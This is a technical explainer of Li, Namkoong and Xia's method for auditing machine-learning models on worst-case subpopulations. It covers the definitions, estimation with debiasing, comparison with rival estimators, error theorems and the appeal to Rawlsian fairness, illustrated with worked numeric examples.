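# Li, Namkoong and Xia's method for evaluating models on worst-case subpopulations

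## Defining the audit: which subpopulations count and what loss is acceptable

Worst-case subpopulation evaluation tests a trained machine-learning model before it is deployed. An auditor picks a minimum subpopulation size, say 10% of the data, and works out the highest average loss the model could have on any subpopulation at least that large. Loss measures how bad a prediction is. The test needs only evaluation data, which are labelled examples not used to train the model.

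Auditing subpopulations is useful because a model can perform terribly on a group that makes up 5% of the data with little effect on its average performance. If that group is more common where the model is used, the average will also be a bad forecast of how well the model performs there. Statisticians call this distribution shift, a difference between the data that developers built or tested a model on and the data it meets in use.

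Checking a model on a list of groups works when the list includes the groups that matter. Frequently it doesn't, because the badly served group is an intersection nobody thought to list. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2021) give an example in *Evaluating model performance under worst-case subpopulations*, using warfarin, a common blood thinner whose right dose differs between patients by as much as a factor of ten. They plotted the squared error of the best available dose-prediction model by age, by race, and by both together. The error varied far more across the combinations than across either attribute alone. Some extra variation would appear by chance, since averages over smaller groups are noisier, but checking age and race separately would miss whatever part of it is real.

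In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) constructed an example of a classifier that looks fair on race and sex separately but not in combination. The population is split evenly and independently into black and white, men and women, and the classifier gives a positive label only to black men and white women. Half the men, half the women, half the black people and half the white people get a positive label, but no black women or white men do. Real systems produce milder versions of this problem. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), summarising experiments from 2019, reports that common fairness algorithms often pass on single attributes while failing substantially on intersections.

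Li, Namkoong and Xia, all at Columbia Business School, presented their test at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2021. In July 2024 they released an extended version (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) with a better estimator and more theory. A December 2025 revision added Daksh Mittal as a fourth author, and *Mathematics of Operations Research* has published the work as *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-Case Subpopulations*. The definitions below come from the 2021 paper and also appear in the 2024 version.

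### The worst-case loss

The auditor begins by choosing the core attributes, written Z: the variables by which subpopulations may be told apart. Z might be age and race, or the length of a document, or the place and year of a photograph. The conditional risk, μ(Z), is the model's expected loss among cases with given values of Z:

μ(Z) = E[loss | Z]

The auditor sees only one loss per case and has to estimate the expected loss μ(Z) from the evaluation data. For the definitions, we treat μ(Z) as known and suppose that Z sorts the data into five groups.

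| Group | Share of the data | Conditional risk μ(Z) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 1 |
| B | 30% | 2 |
| C | 15% | 3 |
| D | 10% | 5 |
| E | 5% | 9 |

The average loss is 2.4, which gives little hint of group E.

Now for what counts as a subpopulation. Write P_Z for the distribution of Z in the data and α for the subpopulation size, the smallest share that the auditor is willing to consider. A distribution Q_Z qualifies if

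P_Z = aQ_Z + (1 − a)Q′_Z for some a ≥ α,

where Q′_Z is whatever remains. In other words, the data must be a blend in which Q_Z has a share of at least α. This is looser than it may look. A subpopulation can include half of group D and leave out the other half; it need not follow any line that a person would draw. The one restriction is that no kind of case may have more than 1/α times its weight in the data. At α = 10%, group E can therefore fill at most half of a subpopulation.

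The worst-case subpopulation loss, W_α, is the highest average of μ(Z) under any qualifying Q_Z. The paper calls it worst-case subpopulation performance, an awkward name because higher values are worse. In the example, the worst subpopulation of size 10% consists of all of E and half of D, so W is (9 + 5)/2 = 7. At 20%, it includes all of E, all of D and a third of C, and W falls to 5.5. At 100%, W is the plain average, 2.4.

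The method ranks cases by conditional risk and averages that risk over the worst α share. In finance, this average is called the conditional value-at-risk. The important difference is that investors normally apply it to the losses themselves, while the method applies it to expected losses given Z.

As written, the definition calls for a search over infinitely many distributions. Li and colleagues borrow a standard result that replaces the search with a choice of one number, η:

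W_α = min over η of { E[(μ(Z) − η)₊]/α + η }

The subscript plus means that negative values count as zero. For any threshold η, the average of μ(Z) over a subpopulation is η plus the average of μ(Z) − η. Replacing negative differences with zero doesn't lower that average. Since no case has more than 1/α times its original weight, the average of the resulting differences is at most E[(μ(Z) − η)₊]/α. So η + E[(μ(Z) − η)₊]/α is an upper bound on W_α for every η. The lowest of these bounds equals W_α, and it occurs where η is the conditional risk that separates the worst α share from the rest.

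At α = 20%, that threshold is 3, group C's risk. Group D's risk exceeds it by 2 and group E's by 6, so the expected excess is 0.10 × 2 + 0.05 × 6 = 0.5. Dividing by 0.2 gives 2.5, and adding 3 gives 5.5, as before. Setting η to either 2 or 5 gives 6.

### Choosing Z

Z can be a single variable or everything the auditor has, including the model's inputs X and the true label Y. It can mix discrete and continuous variables, and Li and colleagues also allow a written description of the input. They present this flexibility as a strength, but the choice of Z is also where an audit can most easily go wrong.

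A coarse choice of Z can hide a high-risk group. If the auditor of the five groups has recorded only one attribute, which puts A and E in one category and B, C and D in the other, the two categories have conditional risks of about 1.9 and 2.8, so W_α can't exceed 2.8 at any subpopulation size. Group E still has a risk of 9, but the audit can't detect it. Adding variables to Z can raise W_α or leave it unchanged but never lower it, so an auditor who wants a flattering result can easily get one by leaving variables out.

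Including too few variables in Z causes a second problem. The definition lets the distribution of Z vary but fixes the expected loss at each value of Z. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, discuss when this is too optimistic. For example, a model may predict reoffending from the type of crime, while the groups of interest are defined by race. If income and location also matter but are unmeasured, the relation between crime type and reoffending probably differs between racial groups. A worst case over crime types alone would then understate how high the loss can be for one of those groups.

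At the other extreme, Z contains X and Y in full. For a fixed model these determine the loss, so μ(Z) is the loss on each case, and a subpopulation can be a set of cases that share only bad luck. Suppose group A's average of 1 comes from a loss of 0 on nine cases in ten and 10 on the tenth, while losses within the other groups are constant. The unlucky cases make up 4% of the data. They now rank above group E, and W at 10% rises from 7 to 9. The result is absurd when the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Any classifier that errs on at least an α share of cases then has a W_α of 1, because the worst subpopulation consists entirely of its mistakes. Kearns and colleagues raise the same objection to protecting every conceivable subgroup, since any imperfect classifier is unfair to the people it got wrong.

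*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a forecaster who predicts an 80% chance of rain in a city on each of ten days. It rains on eight of them, and the mayor complains that the forecast was far too gloomy about the two sunny days. But nobody could have identified those days beforehand, and errors on a group that can be picked out only in hindsight are not evidence of a bad forecast.

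Including the label in Z is still sometimes right. If the mix of labels may change after deployment, an auditor has reason to check how the model does on the hard classes, so Li and colleagues run their satellite-image audit both with and without the label. For Warfarin they set Z equal to all of X, which covers every recorded patient feature but not the correct dose. In the extended version they call this choice "extra conservative" and defend it on medical grounds, arguing that the guarantee should hold for all patients, whatever their genes or existing conditions. That seems a reasonable default where errors can injure people, provided there is enough data to estimate μ(Z) over so many variables.

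### Choosing a size, or an acceptable loss

Sometimes the auditor already has a commitment that determines α, such as good performance on any fifth of the data. Otherwise, Li and colleagues suggest using a proxy group. For example, a hospital may want a dosing model to work for patients of every race aged 50 or over. The auditor finds which race has the fewest patients in that age range and uses that group's share of the data as α, which is 5% in the Warfarin data. The guarantee then applies to every group of at least that size that Z can describe, including groups nobody named.

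A proxy group only sets the subpopulation size, α. If D were the proxy in the example, α would be 10% and W would be 7, although D's own risk is 5. An auditor who only cares about D should measure D's risk directly. There is also a practical limit to how small α can be, because the estimate has to come from the records of that share of patients. In the Warfarin data, 5% of the 4,788 patients is about 240 people.

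An auditor may find it easier to name a tolerable loss than a size. The certificate of robustness, α*, is then the smallest subpopulation size at which W_α is still within that limit:

α* = inf{α : W_α ≤ acceptable loss}

A smaller α* is better. With an acceptable loss of 5 in the example, α* is 25%, because the worst quarter of the data consists of E, D and two-thirds of C and has an average loss of exactly 5. Every subpopulation of at least that size has an average loss of at most 5, but at any smaller size, some subpopulation's average loss exceeds 5.

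Only group E, 5% of the data, has a conditional risk above 5, so this result does not mean that a quarter of the data has an unacceptable loss. The rest of that quarter is included because E's losses are high enough to pull up the average for the whole quarter. Because α* describes averages over large sets, a reader who wants to know how many people the model fails needs the distribution of μ(Z) itself.

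In the extended version, Li and colleagues avoid committing to one size by averaging W_α over several, with more weight on the sizes that worry the auditor most. Equal weights on the worst 10% and on the whole population would give the example a score of (7 + 2.4)/2 = 4.7. An auditor can also take the worst case over a set of such weightings. Under mild conditions, the measures built this way include every coherent risk measure that depends only on how risk is distributed. Coherent measures satisfy four axioms from financial mathematics, one being that a model with lower risk everywhere can't score worse. This approach is more flexible, but the resulting number is harder to explain to a hospital board.

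All of this assumes that the loss tracks the harm in question. *Decision-Focused Evaluation of Worst-Case Distribution Shift* (2024) distinguishes its approach from several methods for finding the shifts that hurt a model most, including the 2021 paper's. It studies models that help allocate treatments or public services. People are affected by the allocation, and the shift that worsens the predictions most may not be the one that worsens the allocation most.

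### Fixed groups, structured groups and robust training

If the auditor knows the relevant groups and has enough data on each, a table of losses by group is better than W_α because it shows which group has the high loss. W_α becomes useful when Z is continuous, when there are too many combinations of attributes to list, or when nobody trusts the list of groups.

Earlier work had moved beyond short lists of subgroups. Kearns and colleagues ask for equal rates of positive labels, or of false positives, across every subgroup that a class of simple rules can define using the protected attributes. In one experiment the rules were linear thresholds on 18 attributes. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues ask that predicted probabilities be accurate on every sufficiently large set that a bounded computation can identify, such as a combination of four attributes or a small decision tree. Li and colleagues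 describe these subgroups as finite in number, but Kearns and colleagues explicitly allow infinitely many.

But both of those papers set a standard of equality or accuracy across groups, while W_α measures how high the loss gets. They also limit the subgroups by the complexity of the rule that defines them, whereas Li and colleagues limit them by size and by the choice of Z. Kearns and colleagues prove that checking a classifier against even simple classes of subgroups is hard in the worst case, though ordinary learning heuristics often manage it in practice. W_α requires no search over subgroups, because once μ(Z) is known, the worst subpopulation of a given size is the top of the ranking by μ(Z). The difficulty is in estimating μ(Z), since a poor fit can indicate a bad subpopulation that doesn't exist or hide one that does.

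Duchi and colleagues, including Namkoong, had already proposed training models to do well in the worst case, by choosing the model's parameters to minimise the same quantity with X in place of Z. They reported good results on tasks that included predicting reoffending and scoring the similarity of sentences. Li and colleagues give several reasons for auditing a model instead of training it this way. Each step of the earlier training procedure requires solving an optimisation problem with n² variables for n examples, which would be about 5.9 billion variables for the 76,863 training images in the satellite audit. The guarantees also weaken quickly as the number of variables in X grows. The error shrinks roughly like n^(−1/d) with d variables, so halving it when there are ten variables takes about a thousand times as much data. A deep network can also fit its training data so closely that the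 training losses no longer show which cases are hard.

An audit on fresh data avoids these problems and works for any model, however its developers trained it, but it can't repair the model. Li, Namkoong and Xia acknowledge that they chose the narrower goal. Their choice seems sound, because developers improve models with many heuristics that come with no guarantee, and a check that applies to all of them is useful.

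### The appeal to Rawls

Li and colleagues write that their approach "instantiates Rawls' theory of distributive justice". They are referring to the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which holds that inequalities are just only if they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Here, loss takes the place of the goods that society distributes. The idea comes from *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018), by Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, including Namkoong. In their model, users who suffer high losses leave, so their group shrinks in the next round of training data and the retrained model serves its remaining members even worse. In one simulation, two groups began with equal size and similar accuracy, and after 500 rounds one had almost disappeared. Protecting the worst-off group keeps it from leaving, which parallels Rawls's claim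 that the difference principle is stable because the least advantaged have reason to go along with it.

One might object that W_α is an average, whereas Rawls cared about whoever is at the very bottom. Rigobon (2023) argues similarly in *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness* that minimising the worst average loss among groups is Rawlsian between groups but utilitarian within them. Rigobon thinks that minimising the single worst individual loss comes closer to Rawls. In the five-group example, suppose a new version of the model raises E's risk from 9 to 11 and lowers D's from 5 to 4. W at 20% stays at 5.5 and α* at 25%, although the worst-off group is now worse off.

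Rawls's text allows more averaging than this suggests. As *Who are the least advantaged?* points out, Rawls denied that the least advantaged are the single worst-off individual, and the difference principle accepts some trade-offs among members of the least advantaged group. Rawls also admitted a "serious difficulty" in saying where that group ends, and tried cut-offs such as half the median income. An auditor faces much the same difficulty in choosing α.

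The fit is worse on who belongs to the group. Rawls's group is the lowest income class, the people with the poorest expectations of income, wealth and positions of authority, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Original Position* explains. W_α's group is the people with the highest expected loss under one particular model. They may be rich people with unusual records, and the group would change with a different model. A low loss also doesn't always mean that a person benefits. If a lender's model correctly predicts that a poor applicant will default, its loss on that applicant is low, but the applicant still gets no loan. Rigobon at least states the assumption the comparison needs, that loss stands for the harm a person suffers.

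The difference principle is also a rule for choosing between arrangements. An auditor who compares several models and picks the one with the lowest W_α applies something like Rawls's rule, with loss standing in for life prospects. Passing a single model because its W_α falls below a limit doesn't follow that rule, since the auditor hasn't checked whether another model would serve the same people better.

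## Estimating the worst-case loss from evaluation data

W_α is the average of μ(Z) over the worst α share of the data, so it would be easy to compute if the auditor knew μ(Z). But the evaluation data contains only one loss for each case. For example, the auditor can see how wrong a dosing model was about one 71-year-old, but needs to know its average error on similar patients.

Ranking the individual losses and averaging the largest ones can overestimate the worst-case subpopulation loss, because it treats chance errors as if they formed a group. This amounts to including every input and the label in Z. Suppose a classifier has a 10% error rate in every group, with a loss of 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Then μ(Z) is 0.1 everywhere, and W_α is 0.1 at every subpopulation size. But the worst 10% of the individual losses are all errors, so they average 1, and the worst 20% average 0.5, which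 is five times W_α.

Averaging losses within groups removes most of the random variation if Z sorts the data into a few large groups. But if Z includes age, weight and a dozen genetic markers, almost every patient has a unique combination, and the average over a group of one is just that patient's raw loss. The auditor then has to use regression to estimate each patient's expected loss from the losses of similar patients.

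### Fitting the risk, then ranking it

Li and colleagues estimate W_α in two stages, using different data for each:

1. Split the evaluation data into a fitting part and a ranking part.
2. On the fitting part, run a regression that predicts the audited model's loss from Z.
3. On the ranking part, use that regression to predict a risk for every case, and put the predictions into the dual formula in place of μ(Z).
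4. Swap the two parts, repeat, and average the two answers.

The regression minimises the squared difference between predicted and observed losses. μ(Z) has the smallest expected squared difference of any function of Z, so the auditor can use any regression method that predicts losses well, and can choose between methods by cross-validation. For their own audits, Li and colleagues used gradient-boosted decision trees, a method that adds up the predictions of many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the ones before it.

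μ̂ denotes the fitted risk, and Ŵ_α denotes the plug-in estimate. To compute Ŵ_α, the auditor sorts the ranking part of the data by predicted risk and averages the predictions in the top α share. The auditor ranks separate cases because a flexible regression partly memorises the losses in its own fitting data, so its predictions for those cases would be closer to the raw losses.

This estimate uses only the values of Z from the ranking part. It uses that part's observed losses only after the two parts swap roles, to fit the other regression. The debiased estimate also uses those losses to correct for error in the fitted regression.

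Li and colleagues find the certificate α* by bisection. Ŵ_α never rises as α grows, so the auditor can try a size in the middle of the range, check whether the estimated loss is acceptable, and discard half the range. In the five-group example with an acceptable loss of 5, a size of 50% gives 3.6 and passes, so α* is at most 50%. Next, 25% gives exactly 5 and passes, 12.5% gives 6.6 and fails, and later tries converge on 25%. Ten tries narrow α* to a tenth of a percentage point. They take almost no computation, since μ̂ doesn't depend on α and the auditor fits it only once.

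### What a bad fit does

These estimates depend on the regression. If it finds no pattern, it predicts the average loss for everyone. In the five-group example, the estimated worst-case loss would then be 2.4 at every α. If the highest acceptable loss were 5, the model would get a perfect certificate even though group E has a risk of 9.

Milder smoothing is more likely in practice. Suppose the fit pulls every group's risk halfway towards the average, which puts E at 5.7 and D at 3.7. The plug-in estimate for the worst 10% is then 4.7, when the right answer is 7. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021) warn in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* that regularisation, the usual way to stop a regression from overfitting, can smooth over rare cases with high losses. Unless the dataset is large, the estimate may therefore be too low at the small subpopulation sizes that auditors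 tend to care about.

A noisy fit can overstate the worst-case loss. Suppose twenty equal groups all have a true error rate of 10%, and each group's rate is estimated from 50 cases. By chance, some groups will have eight or nine errors instead of five. The two groups with the highest estimates make up 10% of the data, and their estimated error rate will average about 17%. The plug-in estimate therefore indicates a bad subpopulation where none exists. The error is larger than ordinary noise would produce because ranking the groups by estimated rate selects the largest overestimates.

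An auditor who sees only the plug-in estimate can't easily tell which of these errors is at work, or whether they happen to cancel.

### Correcting the fit with observed losses

The extended version adds a correction. For each held-out case, let τ̂(Z) be 1/α if the predicted risk is at or above the cut-off for the worst α share, and 0 otherwise. The debiased estimate is

Ŵ_α + average of τ̂(Z) × (loss − μ̂(Z)).

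The flagged cases make up about α of the data, so dividing by α turns an average over everyone into an average over the flagged cases. The correction is the average observed loss among the flagged cases minus their average predicted loss. If the regression predicts an average loss of 5.5 for these cases and the observed losses average 6.1, the correction adds 0.6. In effect, the regression now only has to pick out the worst share of the data, because the estimate of the average loss in that share comes from the observed losses.

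Small errors in μ̂ distort the plug-in estimate by giving flagged cases the wrong values and by flagging some of the wrong cases. The correction removes the error from the wrong values, which is proportional to the error in μ̂. Flagging the wrong cases matters less, because the cases that a small error moves across the cut-off have nearly the same risk as the ones they replace. The error this leaves in the estimate falls to about a quarter when the error in μ̂ halves.

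The half-smoothed fit still gives the right ranking, so the worst tenth consists of E and half of D. Its observed losses average 7, and the correction adds the missing 2.3. With the noisy fit, the two unlucky groups have an error rate of about 10% on fresh data, so the correction removes the spurious 7 points.

The constant fit, by contrast, gives every case the same predicted risk, so the formula flags everyone. The observed losses average 2.4, as predicted, and the estimate stays at 2.4 because the correction can't identify a group that the regression has missed.

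This makes the debiased estimate's error one-sided. If the flagged share really is α of the data, it is one of the subpopulations covered by the worst case, so its true average risk can't exceed W_α. Apart from sampling noise, a wrong fit can then only make the debiased estimate too low. Kallus (2022), in *Treatment Effect Risk*, proves the matching result for treatment effects, where a bad fit makes the harm to the worst-affected people look smaller than it is. So a high debiased estimate is good evidence that the model does badly on some subpopulation, but a low one may only mean that the regression didn't find it, which is a drawback in a test meant to clear models for deployment.

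To use all the data, Li, Namkoong and Xia replace the two-way split with K-fold cross-fitting. The auditor divides the data into K folds, say five. For each fold, the auditor fits μ̂ and the cut-off on the other four, then computes the plug-in estimate and its correction on the fold left out. The final estimate is the average of the five corrected estimates. Each regression uses 80% of the data instead of half, and no case is scored by a regression that was fitted to its loss. The cut-off depends only on values of Z, so the auditor can also estimate it from unlabelled cases, which are usually cheap.

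Both parts of the technique come from work on treatment effects. In *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations*, Jeong and Namkoong (2020) studied how a treatment would affect the subpopulation of a given size that it serves worst. In their 2009 survey data, the estimated effect of Medicaid enrolment on doctors' visits among Hispanic US citizens changed sign depending on whether people had a professional degree. Because each person either gets the treatment or doesn't, its effect on that person can't be observed. Jeong and Namkoong therefore fitted an expected effect given each person's characteristics, put it into the same dual formula, and added a correction term whose expected value is zero when the fits are right. This correction also has to account for each person's chance of being treated. Auditing a model is easier because the loss is observed in every case.

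The extended version still estimates α* from the plug-in estimate without the correction, so errors in the fit carry over to the certificate. Bisection needs an estimate that never rises as α grows, but the debiased estimate can rise. Kallus handles the same problem by computing estimates at many sizes and rearranging them so that they never rise with size. An auditor could do the same and use the rearranged estimates to find a corrected α*.

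### Holding some variables fixed

Subbaswamy and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University published a similar method, also in 2021. Its main addition is letting the auditor hold the distribution of some variables fixed. Suppose a hospital wants to know how a diagnostic model would perform if doctors ordered blood tests differently for the same kinds of patients. An unrestricted search for the worst subpopulation may return one with a very different mix of ages, from which the hospital would learn little about test ordering. Their method requires the worst subpopulation to have the same distribution of the fixed variables as the full data, so the search takes the worst α share within each kind of patient.

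Their notation is a trap for anyone comparing the papers. They write the subpopulation size as 1 − α, except in an appendix proof that switches to α, and they use Z for the variables held fixed. In the notation used here, their estimate is the average over held-out cases of

η̂ + [(μ̂ − η̂)₊ + 1{μ̂ ≥ η̂}(loss − μ̂)]/α,

where 1{…} is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The cut-off η̂ can depend on the fixed variables, and the auditor fits it on the other folds along with μ̂.

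Li, Namkoong and Xia tested the method on a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, using data from 10,000 held-out emergency patients at one hospital. They held demographics and disease status fixed and let test ordering vary. A second hospital in the same network had similar patients but ordered the relevant test for 23% of them, compared with 11% at the first. In the first hospital's data, the worst-case subpopulation had a 23% ordering rate when it made up 39% of the data. The model's estimated accuracy on that subpopulation roughly matched its actual accuracy at the second hospital.

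The close match is encouraging, but it comes from one pair of hospitals, and the researchers used the second hospital's ordering rate to choose the subpopulation size. An auditor can't count on a close match elsewhere, because a worst-case estimate is only a lower bound on accuracy, and here the real change happened to be about as bad as the worst case.

Many cases in Subbaswamy and colleagues' data had the same predicted risk, because the variable they let vary was discrete. Such ties also cause errors in the debiased formula. With the half-smoothed fit, for example, the cut-off for the worst 10% falls at group D, and the formula includes all of D when only half belongs. The correction is then 2.95 instead of 2.3, which makes the estimate too high, at 7.65. Subbaswamy and colleagues break ties by adding a tiny random number to each predicted risk, up to 0.00001 in the sepsis test. They prove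 that this changes the worst-case loss being estimated by no more than the largest number added. An auditor using boosted trees might want to do the same, since trees can give many cases the same prediction even when Z is continuous.

### Is the rival estimate debiased?

In the July 2024 text of the extended version, Li, Namkoong and Xia say that the proof behind Subbaswamy and colleagues' estimator is wrong and that the estimator "does not appear debiased". Their own method fits μ̂ and the flag τ̂, then minimises over η afresh on the held-out fold. Subbaswamy and colleagues fit η beforehand, so errors in η might affect the result.

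Whether they do is a matter of calculus. Neither paper contains the following check, which covers the case with no fixed variables. Hold the fits constant and average over fresh data. Observed losses average to μ(Z) at each value of Z, so the predicted risks cancel everywhere except in the flag, and the estimator's expected value is

V(μ̂, η) = η + E[1{μ̂(Z) ≥ η}(μ(Z) − η)]/α.

When μ̂ equals μ and η is the true cut-off, V equals W_α. The estimator is debiased if small errors in μ̂ or η have no first-order effect on V.

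If μ̂ equals μ, V is the upper bound from the dual formula, and its slope in η is 1 − P(μ(Z) ≥ η)/α. Exactly α of the data lies above the true cut-off, so the slope is zero there and the bound is at its minimum.

If η stays at the true cut-off and μ̂ changes from μ to μ + tg, where g is any bounded function and t is small, V changes only through cases that the error moves across the cut-off. The true risk of such a case lies within t|g| of the cut-off, so each one changes the sum by at most order t. If μ(Z) has a density at the cut-off, the share of such cases is also of order t. The total change is therefore of order t², and the first derivative is zero. The first derivative is also zero when μ̂ and η change together.

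So the estimator does appear to be debiased, at least when μ(Z) has a positive density at the cut-off, which Subbaswamy and colleagues assume. The complaint about their proof is better founded. They cite Danskin's theorem, which concerns the derivatives of optimised values, for an expression that contains no optimisation. They also differentiate as if the flag moved smoothly from its true value to its estimated one, although it jumps between 0 and 1. The jump produces an extra term, but that term has an expected value of zero at the true values, so their conclusion still holds.

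Kallus provides independent support with an estimator for treatment effects that has the same form, with the cut-off fitted separately. He proves that small errors in any of the fits have no first-order effect on the estimate. He attributes this to the same optimisation structure, in which the curve is flat at its minimum, so a rough estimate of the cut-off is good enough.

When no variables are held fixed, the two estimators hardly differ in practice. Given the same μ̂ and cut-off, their corrections are identical. Subbaswamy and colleagues evaluate the dual formula at the fitted cut-off, while Li, Namkoong and Xia take its minimum over all cut-offs, so the first estimate is never lower than the second. The gap shrinks with the square of the error in the cut-off. An auditor could reasonably use either, but would need Subbaswamy and colleagues' method to hold the patient mix fixed.

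## Judging how far the estimate can be trusted

Both estimators return a number however poor the regression is, so an auditor needs to know how wrong that number could be. In the 2021 paper, Li and colleagues begin by splitting the plug-in estimate's error in two:

W_α(μ) − Ŵ_α(μ̂) = [W_α(μ) − W_α(μ̂)] + [W_α(μ̂) − Ŵ_α(μ̂)]

W_α(μ̂) is the answer the auditor would get by ranking an unlimited number of cases with the fitted regression. The first bracket is therefore regression error, and the second is sampling error from ranking a limited number of cases. Ranking more cases reduces only the sampling error. For the half-smoothed fit of the five groups, the regression error at α = 10% is 7 − 4.7 = 2.3.

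If μ̂ is off by ε on average, the estimated worst-case loss is off by at most ε/α, because no case can have more than 1/α times its usual weight in a subpopulation. The error gets that large only if all the regression's mistakes fall in the worst α share. The half-smoothed fit is off by 0.68 on average, which gives a limit of 6.8, about three times the actual error. The factor 1/α appears in the 2021 paper's error bounds for the same reason, and it makes them loose for small subpopulations.

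### What the theorems guarantee

Theorem 1 assumes that losses and predicted risks lie between 0 and some maximum B. With probability at least 1 − 2δ,

|W_α − Ŵ_α| ≤ (CB/α) × [√r* + √(log(1/δ)/n₁) + √(log(2/δ)/n₂)] + ‖h* − μ‖/α.

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of cases in the fitting and ranking parts, δ sets the confidence level, and C is an unspecified constant. The two logarithmic terms shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of cases.

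The term r* measures the complexity of the regression class, the set of functions the regression can choose from. It comes from localised Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely functions near the best one in the class can match a random string of pluses and minuses. A class that matches random signs well can also overfit the losses. For simple classes, r* is roughly v log(n₁/v)/n₁, where v is the VC dimension, the largest number of points the class can split in every possible way.

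The function h* has the lowest expected squared error in the class. Its root-mean-square distance from the true conditional risk μ, written ‖h* − μ‖, is called misspecification. If the true risk is a curve and the class contains only straight lines, misspecification stays positive however much data the auditor collects. A richer class reduces misspecification but increases r*.

For deep networks r* is so large that Theorem 1 is useless. Theorem 2 replaces it with the regression's performance on fresh data. With probability at least 1 − 3δ,

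|W_α − Ŵ_α| ≤ (1/α) × {√[Δ(μ̂) − Δ(h*)]₊ + CB(log(1/δ)/n₂)^(1/4) + ‖h* − μ‖},

where Δ(h) is the mean squared error of h when it predicts the losses in the ranking part. Li and colleagues call this result "dimension-free". The number of variables in Z and the size of the regression class matter only through how well the regression predicts losses it hasn't seen. If the class is convex, so that a blend of any two of its functions also belongs to it, the misspecification term can use the average absolute distance instead, which is never larger.

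The price is the fourth root. Halving the sampling term takes sixteen times as much data.

This bound is far from a usable margin. Suppose the auditor ranks 10,000 cases, with α = 5%, δ = 0.05 and C = 1. The sampling term alone is 20 × (3.0/10,000)^(1/4), or about 2.6 times B, even though the true and estimated values both lie between 0 and B and so can't differ by more than B. The term drops below B only at about 480,000 cases, and reaching 0.1B takes about 4.8 billion. A different C would change these figures, but the proof gives no value for it. Even with that many cases, the confidence level is 85%, because the theorem holds with probability 1 − 3δ.

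The other two terms are no easier to determine. The auditor doesn't know h*, so Li and colleagues suggest replacing Δ(h*) with the lowest mean squared error that any function in the class achieves on the ranking data. This is safe because it can only make the bound larger. With a very flexible class, however, some function will fit every loss almost exactly, so that minimum will be close to zero. This leaves the square root of Δ(μ̂), which includes all the random variation in the losses. For example, if a classifier has a 10% error rate in every group and a regression correctly predicts 0.1 for everyone, Δ(μ̂) is about 0.09. Its square root is 0.3, and dividing by 5% gives 6, so the error bound is six times the maximum loss even though the regression is perfect. This is a serious weakness because Theorem 2 was meant for flexible classes.

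The auditor can't measure misspecification from the data. The expected squared error of h* is the noise in the losses plus ‖h* − μ‖², and with one loss per case the auditor sees only the total. Failing to find a regression that predicts better is only weak evidence that the current one is well specified, although finding one would prove that the current one had missed something.

Li and colleagues write that these results allow valid upper confidence bounds even when Z is high-dimensional and the regression is a deep network. That claim seems too strong, since nobody can compute the bound without knowing C and the misspecification. Theorem 2 does establish that the error goes to zero if the regression approaches the true risk and the amount of ranking data grows, and that the limit on the error increases in proportion to 1/α. Li and colleagues conjecture that the difficulty at small α is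 fundamental, because the worst-case loss depends on only an α share of the data.

Theorem 3 carries these bounds over to the certificate α*. Suppose that at any fixed size α, the estimated worst-case loss is within U/α of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ. The auditor picks a floor α₀, the smallest size of interest. Then, with the same probability, either α* is below the floor, which is good news about the model, or

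|α*/α̂ − 1| ≤ U / (average of (μ̂(Z) − q̂)₊),

where α̂ is the estimated certificate and q̂ is the cut-off in predicted risk for the worst share of size α₀ or α̂, whichever is smaller. The denominator is large when predicted risk climbs steeply beyond the cut-off. If it is nearly flat there, W_α barely changes with α, and a small error in the loss moves the certificate a long way.

In the five-group example with an acceptable loss of 5, α̂ is 25% if the fit is right. If U is 0.05, the estimated loss at that size is within 0.2 of the truth. With a floor of 25%, the average excess over the cut-off is 0.5, and α* is at most 27.5%, which is 10% above the estimate. If the auditor lowers the floor to 10%, the average excess falls to 0.2 and the guarantee becomes looser, with α* either below 10% or between about 19% and 31%.

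### A confidence interval, under conditions

The debiased estimate has a guarantee that an auditor can compute. In the extended version, Li and colleagues prove a central limit theorem: as the number of cases n grows, the estimate's error approaches a normal distribution whose spread shrinks like 1/√n. A 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96σ̂/√n, where σ̂² estimates

Var((μ(Z) − q)₊)/α² + Var(τ(Z)(loss − μ(Z))).

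Here q is the cut-off for the worst α share, and τ(Z) is the flag from the debiased formula. The first variance comes from differences in risk within the worst share, and the second comes from randomness in the losses there.

This interval can be far narrower than the bounds above. Suppose a classifier's error rate runs evenly from 20% to 40% across the worst 5% of cases, so that W_α is 30%. With 10,000 cases, the formula gives a margin of about 4 percentage points, compared with 260 for Theorem 2's sampling term with C at 1. The margin also grows more slowly than those bounds as α shrinks, roughly like 1/√α, because it depends mainly on the αn or so cases in the worst subpopulation.

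The interval can be trusted, though, only if the regression's error shrinks faster than n^(−1/3). Li and colleagues measure that error at the value of Z where it is largest, so it isn't enough for the average error to shrink this fast. The debiased estimate's leftover error is roughly the square of the regression error, so at this rate it falls faster than n^(−2/3) and soon becomes negligible beside sampling error of order n^(−1/2). The required rate is easier to reach when Z has few variables. For a general function of d variables with s derivatives, the best achievable rate is about n^(−s/(2s+d)), which is faster than n^(−1/3) only if s exceeds d. An auditor who puts twenty variables into Z is therefore assuming that the true risk has some simpler structure.

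The theorem also assumes that μ(Z) has a positive density at the cut-off, so some cases must have risks just above and just below it, with no large block exactly on it. A purely discrete Z violates this assumption. The five groups have only five risk levels, and at α = 10% every case in group D has a risk exactly at the cut-off. An auditor with a few large groups can use ordinary group averages instead, but if Z has thousands of rare combinations, each has too few cases for a reliable average.

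The density condition applies to the fitted risk as well as the true one. Boosted trees are step functions, so their predictions take finitely many values and have no density. Li and colleagues use boosted trees in their own audits, so the theorem as written doesn't cover those audits. The steps may be too small to matter, and random tie-breaking would smooth them.

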